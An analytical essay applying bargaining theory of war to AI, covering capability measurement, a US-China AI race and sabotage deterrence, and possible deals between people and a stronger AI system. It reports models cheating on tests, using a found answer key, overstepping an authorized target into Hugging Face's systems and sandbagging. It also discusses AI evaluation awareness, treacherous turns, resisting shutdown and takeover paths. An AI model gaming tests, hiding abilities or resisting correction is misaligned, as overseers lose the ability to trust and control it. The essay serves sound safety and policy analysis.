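METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is about the same as for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

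METR did not consider any of these figures robust. But based on the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had shared, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure ordinary programming. In a conflict, though, finding flaws in someone else's computer system would be an advantage, so the lowest figure may leave out an ability that matters. The highest figure may overstate what the system can do, because exploiting a flaw in a test may be much easier than doing the task.

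Scores can also change without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarize long games.

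The next model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar difference. Its best score was 62.7 percent with software that treats all companies' models alike and 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model and test | Lower result | Higher result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | Whether cheating counted as failure or success |
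| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% | 38.3% | How much the model could remember |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | 62.7% | 99.9% | Which memory features the model could use |

Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, allows a fair comparison with other models, and its higher score, 99.9 percent, is closer to what the model can do when its developer sets it up well. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard software. When both models used that software, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

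ARC Prize also warns that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels, but this is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent trying to stop it.

As with states, poor measurement matters less when one side is far stronger. Suppose again that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, but that people's estimate of the system's relative strength could be ten times too high or too low.

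| Estimated strength of the system compared with people | Its chance of winning if the estimate is ten times too high | Its chance of winning if the estimate is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 to 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99% | 99.99% |

At 1,000 to 1, people could tell from even this crude estimate that they would almost certainly lose. But they would have to measure the abilities that would decide the conflict, and the system would have to display those abilities.

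### Tests that a model can recognize

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case along with other evidence from AI companies.

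One of their examples is a study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organizations trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The models then took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of being tested. Covert actions became more common when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about tests and rarer when they inserted such reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test.

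*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether 746 records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. It scored each model by how likely it was to rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. But the method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

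A model can also recognize a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic research that looked inside a model for signs of this recognition. The signs appeared in about 26 percent of problems on a programming test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely said they were being tested, though they may sometimes have recognized the test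 without saying so. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects of experimentally changing models' awareness of tests varied in size and direction across models.

Running the same test more often measures a model's behavior in the test more precisely, but does not correct for a difference between the test and real use. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and its developer considers up to 10 percent acceptable. If the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model will scheme 25 percent of the time in real use.

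The same doubt applies to encouraging results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that recognized the test could get the same result. OpenAI also ran the test itself.

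### Models that hold back

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides its true abilities on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team try to identify which ones. The second team judged only one of the five correctly. It missed a model that was sandbagging and wrongly accused all three honest ones. When the researchers also let the second team train the models, it judged two correctly.

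Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in every model that was sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This remedy might not work for the abilities that matter most in a conflict. Demonstrations from other tasks did not restore the hidden performance, and nobody can give a model a correct demonstration of how to defeat humanity. The experiment was also small, and its models underperformed because people had trained them to. A model that underperformed because of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because that reasoning could reveal the behavior, or harder, because the model could adapt.

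Newer research has not solved this problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that methods for detecting deception inside a model vary from model to model and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system with hostile aims might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. In the meantime, it might deliberately fail some of the harder tests. A state that reveals its strength gives its enemy a chance to prepare, but an AI system that revealed its strength might also be retrained or switched off. A hostile AI system therefore has a stronger reason to look weak than China had in 1950, at least until people can no longer stop it.

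Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in "We'd Lose," a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a system could also win in a way that people failed to foresee. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* adds that trying to counter or contain a superintelligent system would be very risky. Even if this argument is right, people could recognize that they would lose without knowing how, as the chess player does. But the chess player has seen the computer win. If an AI system first used a new method in its decisive attack, people would learn of its strength too late to make concessions.

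### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that an AI system could defeat the rest of the world without looking stronger than it. Kokotajlo (2020) writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro later did much the same to the Inca empire, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean.

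In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he thinks the conquerors had better technology and more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples, but were far from overwhelmingly superior. He describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Based on a list of their weapons, he would have expected the Spaniards to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but he estimates that the empires they defeated were about ten thousand times their size.

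Historians dispute the account of a few hundred Spaniards conquering an empire. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* emphasizes the native peoples who fought alongside them against local enemies. The Spaniards also left many native rulers in place and took far longer to gain direct control. Kokotajlo accepts that allies mattered and says they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

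Smallpox and other European diseases also weakened the empires of the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, so it cannot explain all three conquests. His argument is also weakened by his choice of cases, since he began with two of history's most extreme successes and then looked for a third. When someone asked him about failures, he could offer only a rough guess. He says in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He later read several histories and kept his view.

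The Spanish had enough allies in Mexico that the winning side was not tiny, so the conquest is weak evidence that a small technological lead can overcome huge numbers. It is better evidence that comparing two sides' own resources can give the wrong answer about which is stronger when one of them can recruit help. An AI system might gain strength from people who follow its advice or use it against their rivals, and testing the system alone would not measure that.

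Fighting also gave the two sides in Mexico information about each other. The people of Tlaxcala fought Cortés before becoming his allies, and later received privileges such as the right to bear arms. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* suggests that a weaker people might benefit from showing its skill in early skirmishes and then seeking peace. A clash with an AI system could be similarly informative if it stayed limited.

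### What could give a system's strength away

An AI system would find it hard to hide all its abilities. Companies publish their models' scores and sell access to the models, so millions of people see what they can do. Companies also train models to perform well, and would probably retrain or replace one that did badly at everything. To seem weaker than it is, a system would have to hide only the abilities most likely to alarm people, while doing well at related work that might reveal them.

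Gradual progress also gives testers something to compare a model with. METR relied on the trend when its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. If a new model did much worse than its predecessors or competitors at one dangerous task but not at others, testers would have reason to suspect it was holding back. The comparison would be less useful if abilities jumped, or if all the leading models were holding back in the same way.

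Incidents can reveal abilities that tests miss, as the attack on Hugging Face did. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. But METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders depend on companies for some of this evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

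An AI system that wanted concessions rather than a war would have a reason to reveal its strength, especially if people refused to take it seriously. It could do so without attacking anyone, by solving a problem that nobody else could solve. That would be convincing evidence of ability, but people would still have to judge whether the same ability would win a conflict.

Goldstein proposes better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and wargames. Wargames come closest to measuring the chance of victory. But human players can use only the methods they think of, and an AI system playing its own side could hold back.

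## Would other states give way to a country with a visible lead in AI?

According to the basic model of war, if a lead in AI made one country so strong that everyone could see it would win a war, its rivals should settle on its terms without a fight. For this to happen, the lead would have to produce a real military advantage, and rivals would have to wait while the lead grew. The leading country's expected losses from war would also have to be small enough to make its threats believable.

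### From better models to a stronger military

In November 2026, President Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything, but his administration uses the word for AI in general.

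The lead in models may be only a few months. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates the gap between the United States and China, though it leaves out models that companies have not released. China may be further behind in chips, which limit how many copies of a model it can run. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but he was defending American limits on chip sales at the time.

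Neither figure is a probability of winning a war, a difference Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. If a new weapon takes three years to build and put into service, a rival four months behind in AI could have its own version four months after the leader, provided nothing else held it back.

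A short lead could also grow, especially if AI systems took over much of AI research. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, which lets one country get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that anyone knows whether such an advantage is possible.

Two governments can therefore agree about who has the better AI and still disagree about who would win a war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if it could turn its AI lead into force, and 0.5 if it could not. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of managing this, it puts its chance of victory at 0.82. A rival that thinks A has only a 30 percent chance of managing it puts A's chance of victory at 0.62. The estimates differ by 0.2, so no deal is possible unless the two sides' losses from war add up to at least that much.

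### Acting before the lead is complete

Rivals that expect the lead to grow have a reason to attack early, as in any preventive war. In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centers, chip factories, power plants and AI researchers. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins.

Suppose B holds 0.5 of what it and A dispute, and expects to keep only 0.05 if A gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it. Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping A, but B would lose the equivalent of 0.1 to retaliation whether or not it worked. If B is sure that A will gain the lead and use it, doing nothing is worth 0.05 and sabotage is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.22, so B should sabotage A. If B puts the chance of that at one in four, doing nothing is worth 0.39 and sabotage 0.36, so B should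 wait. Sabotage becomes the better choice when the chance is above 37 percent, or above 74 percent if the loss from retaliation is 0.2.

Clearer evidence of A's lead could therefore provoke an attack instead of a concession. Burdette and Demelash examine this danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research institute. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work presents a dilemma because officials need to understand what powerful AI might do, but those who believe in its power may be more willing to attack.

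Leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy its methods. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to use.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that the fear of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through superintelligence, because it would expect them to disable its project. They might begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb its data centers as a last resort. The paper presents MAIM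 as a form of deterrence that may soon exist, and denies that it is calling for attacks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence through the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and is able to damage it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data center was doing civilian or military work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects Chinese spies to follow American projects fairly well, but he thinks China would find it much harder to predict how a new system would change the balance of power, and a sudden breakthrough could leave it no time to respond.

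The threat also lacks an obvious trigger, because computing power and AI abilities grow gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. A leader could expand its project a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war, much like the state making demands in Fearon's model of gradual concessions. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter, and that a rival could show its limits by starting with minor sabotage.

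Even minor sabotage could escalate, since AI data centers also serve the wider economy and the armed forces. Better security might increase this danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might therefore want the United States to leave its projects somewhat exposed to foreign spies and hackers, and to build data centers in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

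Precedents for sabotage, such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, don't show what would happen if two nuclear-armed great powers sabotaged each other's most valuable industry.

Delaney gives his own estimates for the case in which the United States leads:

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
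| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it carries a large risk of war.

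Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare for rapid advances by its enemies, whichever country is ahead.

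### Why nuclear weapons limit the leader

Fearon does not expect AI to end the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion without a powerful ally.

Suppose A would win a conventional war with probability 0.99, already holds half of the prize, and would count nuclear retaliation as a loss 20 times the value of the prize. If r is the chance of retaliation, war is worth 0.99 − 20r to A. War is therefore better for A than keeping its half only if r is below about 2.5 percent.

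To get the risk that low, A would need an almost perfect first strike. If B has 100 nuclear weapons and A has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, there is still almost a 10 percent chance that at least one survives. Fearon argues that A could not estimate its chances reliably, because nobody can test such an attack. B could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide small nuclear devices inside A's territory.

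Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win, even if it would lose a conventional war. A country with a large AI lead might therefore gain concessions from states without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital, but it would have much less power to make a nuclear state capitulate.

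Fearon's argument is a forecast about technology that does not exist yet, and he concedes that an AI system able to control leaders' minds would defeat it. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed its rival was close to being able to launch a reliable first strike might attack out of fear. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI.

### When knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous

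Countries racing to develop AI may also cut safety to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of such a race. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety.

"Racing to the Precipice" found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. The table applies the paper's model to two teams whose abilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Each team values only its own safe victory, so it gets nothing if the other wins.

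| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 0 |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

In this model, when both teams' abilities are known, the risk of disaster depends on the size of the lead. A team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were any more careful, its rival could win by being less careful. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. A team that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe and still win.

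Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later examined the question for races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers experimental evidence that the trailing side takes more risks.

Knowing that it is ahead can also make the leader less willing to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1, a shared pause 0.5 to each side, and losing or a catastrophe 0, a country certain of winning expects 0.85 from racing, so it races. A country with less than a 59 percent chance of winning does better to pause. Doubt about who would win can therefore make an agreement easier.

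A leader might still reveal its progress in the hope that rivals will quit. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites models in which firms do this to drive out cautious competitors. But a state that fears for its survival cannot quit and move to another market, as a firm can.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped is more helpful. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if their rivals did. When they cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition.

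### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

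Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

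TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centers. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The warning channel could help governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. A rule about human involvement might prevent an AI system from starting a war by itself, but it would not reassure a government that fears what the other side's leaders would do with a large lead.

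### What each side could promise

The United States could promise not to use an AI lead to threaten the survival of other states. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. The lead might make the United States so powerful that it would lose little by breaking the promise compared with what it would gain, and later leaders might have different aims.

A public pledge would therefore be weak by itself. The United States could also limit who may use its most powerful systems, or build respect for other countries' sovereignty into the models. Delaney describes a model that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without the same safeguard. He doubts that the United States would constrain itself that much.

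A partial assurance may be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, B attacks if it sees more than a 37 percent chance that A will gain a decisive lead and use it. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such a lead is possible, an 80 percent chance that A would then gain it, and an 80 percent chance that A would then use it against B. Multiplied together, these give a 51 percent chance, so B attacks. If A's promises reduce the last figure to 50 percent, the combined chance falls to 32 percent and B waits.

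China could promise not to sabotage American projects, and to limit its own AI development if the United States did the same. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept such limits. Brundage suggests that both countries could announce major new models in advance, allow visits to research sites and account for how they use most of their advanced chips. A chip can do only so many computations per second, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power was unaccounted for.

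In the Kreps and colleagues volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments may refuse such inspections. Civilian and military AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to examine military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

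## Would people and a stronger AI system settle without a fight?

Governments that fear each other's AI already have diplomats, treaties and some experience of inspections, but people and an AI system with different goals would start with none of these. Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to such a conflict and concludes there is a significant chance that the two sides would fight even if both acted rationally.

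Goldstein's argument covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have roughly human-level power. Such systems would not need a government of their own to go to war, since most of today's wars are civil wars. But he thinks they could build one in steps, starting with strikes against the companies that use them and moving on to shared research, police forces and taxes.

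In Goldstein's version of the model, as in Powell's, war destroys a share d of everything, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. His preprint mistakenly gives these two figures as the ends of the bargaining range. The second figure is the least B will accept, so A can get at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the preprint's formula puts both ends at 0.4, but the correct range is 0.4 to 0.6. The width of the correct range is d for any p.

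The slip does not affect Goldstein's main argument, which is about why the two sides might fail to reach a deal inside the range. He gives three reasons: an AI system's strength would be hard to measure, the balance of power would keep shifting, and the two sides would lack obvious ways to limit a war.

### Power that keeps growing

Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger, which would give people a reason to fight early. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, though some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems may also speed up the research that improves them. A system that expected people to attack early might strike first.

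Under Powell's condition, sudden jumps in the system's chance of winning a war are the most dangerous. If war would destroy a third of everything at stake, it becomes certain only when that chance will rise by more than 50 percentage points in one round. A sudden improvement on a test need not raise it nearly that much. But people who still control the system's computers can switch it off while losing very little. If switching it off destroyed only 1 percent of what was at stake, an expected rise of just over 1 point would be enough to make them do it.

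The most obvious things to bargain over would change the balance of power. An AI system would probably want to improve itself, and people would want to be able to switch it off. Fearon showed that rivals can bargain peacefully over something that brings power if it changes hands in small enough steps. Goldstein therefore seems too pessimistic in seeing no obvious compromise on self-improvement, on the grounds that even a little of it shifts power slightly. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or doesn't.

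Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. While people were still stronger than the AI systems, they would have to enforce the cap against companies and governments that could gain by breaking it.

### Limits on a war

States sometimes limit a war by keeping to a focal point, such as a river or a ban on gas. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

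Two states can expect restraint from each other partly because each could retaliate against the other's cities and civilians. An AI system may have neither, and its data centers may be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing their own civilians. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if that city were attacked.

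The lack of such limits better explains why a war might become total than why one would start. In the basic model, expecting a more destructive war widens the bargaining range. But if the extra destruction would fall only on people, the system could demand more from them.

### When the system is far stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to roughly human-level systems because he thinks strategic models do not apply when one side is vastly stronger. People who step on an anthill do not bargain with the ants, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. He describes human-level power as a wide middle range, but by his own argument about self-improvement, a system might not stay in that range for long.

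Two sides can still reach a deal when war would do the stronger one no harm. Suppose an AI system would win a war with probability 0.99 and fighting would do it no harm, while the harm to people would equal 0.05 of the value of what is in dispute. In Fearon's model, the bargaining range then runs from 0.99 to 1, measured as the system's share. People could give up everything, and the system would have no reason to fight.

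The result can change if the system would also lose something by leaving people in place, since people use land and energy and might build a rival system. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Let k be the system's loss from coexistence, and suppose it bears this loss after any settlement but not after winning a war.

A settlement that gives the system a share x is then worth x − k to it, so it will accept only if x is at least p − cA + k. People will give up at most p + cB, and they cannot give up more than 1. A deal is therefore possible only if p − cA + k is at most 1 and at most p + cB.

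Suppose p is 0.99, cA is 0.01, cB is 0.05 and k is 0.03. To settle, the system would need a share of 0.99 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 1.01, which is more than the whole. People would rather capitulate than fight, but their capitulation would be worth only 0.97 to the system, less than the 0.98 it would get from war. The table keeps cB and k at these values.

| System's chance of winning (p) | System's cost of war (cA) | Least the system will accept | Most that people can give up | Does a deal exist? |
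|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.028 | 1 | No |

Here a larger capability gap makes peace impossible even though both sides know the odds. At p = 0.99, a deal is possible only if k is 0.02 or less. If people were useful to the system, or if it cared even slightly about their survival, the net cost of leaving them in place might be low enough for a deal.

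The example also assumes that the system would keep its word. If it could remove people after they handed over control, it might accept a deal and then break it. People would then face a commitment problem, because they could not enforce the deal once the system was in control.

### Legal rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using trade to make peace more valuable to both sides. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can switch it off or retrain it. If the system shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company would prefer a replacement that shares 80 percent. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it.

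Salib and Goldstein describe the situation between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. For example, each side might get 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Legal penalties would hardly deter a system that already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would help, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

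They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce many small bargains like this, but not a contract not to destroy each other, because the injured side might not survive to sue.

If future trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, attacking would no longer always be better, but each side would still attack if it thought the other was more likely than not to attack. If the value rose to 10, each side would hold back as long as it saw more than a one in six chance that the other would too.

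Courts can enforce contracts against an AI system only while the government behind them is stronger than the system. A stronger system would keep its contracts only if it had more to gain from future trade than from breaking them. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could remain valuable even if AI systems surpassed people at every task, because the systems could specialize in what they did best and leave other work to people.

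That argument shows that human work could still have some value, but not that it would be worth more than the resources people use. A stronger system might also force people to work instead of paying them. In the coexistence example, trade worth 0.01 to the system would reduce its net loss from leaving people in place to 0.02. A deal would then be barely possible, but people would have to give up everything they owned. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not remove the danger.

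### Deals with systems that are still weak

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes that people make deals with AI systems before the systems become too strong. "Early schemers" are systems that secretly work against people but have no reasonable chance of taking over. People would pay them to admit that their goals differ from ours and to help prevent takeover attempts by later systems. According to a short summary of the proposal, a system strong enough to take over would probably refuse such a deal.

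Suppose a system values taking over at 1 and being replaced at 0, and thinks people are 50 percent likely to pay as promised. If its chance of taking over is 1 percent, it should accept a promise of any payment it values above 0.02. If its chance is 60 percent, the promised payment would have to be worth more than 1.2 to it, so even a payment it values as much as taking over would not be enough.

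Some systems might settle for much less. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that if a system's wants are limited, people could satisfy it with a tiny fraction of all future resources. If the system valued that payment at 90 percent of a successful takeover, it should accept the same uncertain promise unless its chance of taking over was above 45 percent. The commenter also suggests that developers train successive generations differently, so that they are less likely to share goals. A weak system would then have less reason to hope that a stronger successor would take over on its behalf.

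In these deals, people are the stronger side, so the system bears the risk that they will break their word. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that because people control AI systems, it is hard for the systems to know whom to believe. A system might be unable to tell a real offer from a test. One idea is to set up a foundation whose trustees would act in the system's interests, although people would still control the courts that could enforce that duty.

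*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that the deals do not depend on long-term human promises. Such deals largely avoid the enforcement problem, but they cannot settle what will happen once AI systems are much stronger.

### Commitments between AI systems

Some AI systems might be able to make each other promises they could not break. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can each commit in advance to a procedure for bargaining. One agent might commit to demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. If the other agent could inspect its workings, neither would need a court to enforce the commitment.

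This could solve a commitment problem between AI systems, but it would not guarantee peace. In DiGiovanni's model, one agent might commit to demanding 50 percent and the other to demanding 70 percent. Bargaining would then fail, and they might fight, even though the model assumes that every commitment is credible and that neither side has private information. Each agent may also have a reason to commit early, hoping that the other will adjust its demands.

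DiGiovanni defines a commitment as credible only relative to those who need to believe it. People might not be able to check a promise that another AI system could verify, and they could not let their own minds be inspected in return. As AI systems became more capable, people would probably have to rely on other AI systems to check such promises.

### Would there be anyone to bargain with?

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal requires one side to want something and the other to know what it is. An AI system might cause a disaster without wanting anything that people could offer. It might also take what it wanted without asking, as states often seize land without first demanding it. If it could win with a surprise attack, it might avoid making a demand because that would give people a chance to prepare.

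People might also face many AI systems with no common leadership. Goldstein suggests making systems so different that they would struggle to act together. That could prevent a joint attack, but a deal with one system would then not bind the others.

An AI system might also gain control without making any threat. A company might let it manage money, and an army might let it organize supplies, because it did these jobs better than their staff. Each of these steps would make later resistance harder, as the serial concessions in Fearon's model do, though they would not be concessions in the sense used for threats between states.

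Unlike Fearon's weaker state, people could lose control even if stopping would have been better for them, because each company would keep the benefit of using the system while everyone shared the danger. Suppose 40 companies each gain 0.001 by giving a system more control, and each lowers people's chance of winning a later conflict by 2 percentage points. Together the companies gain 0.04, while people's chance of winning falls from 95 to 15 percent.

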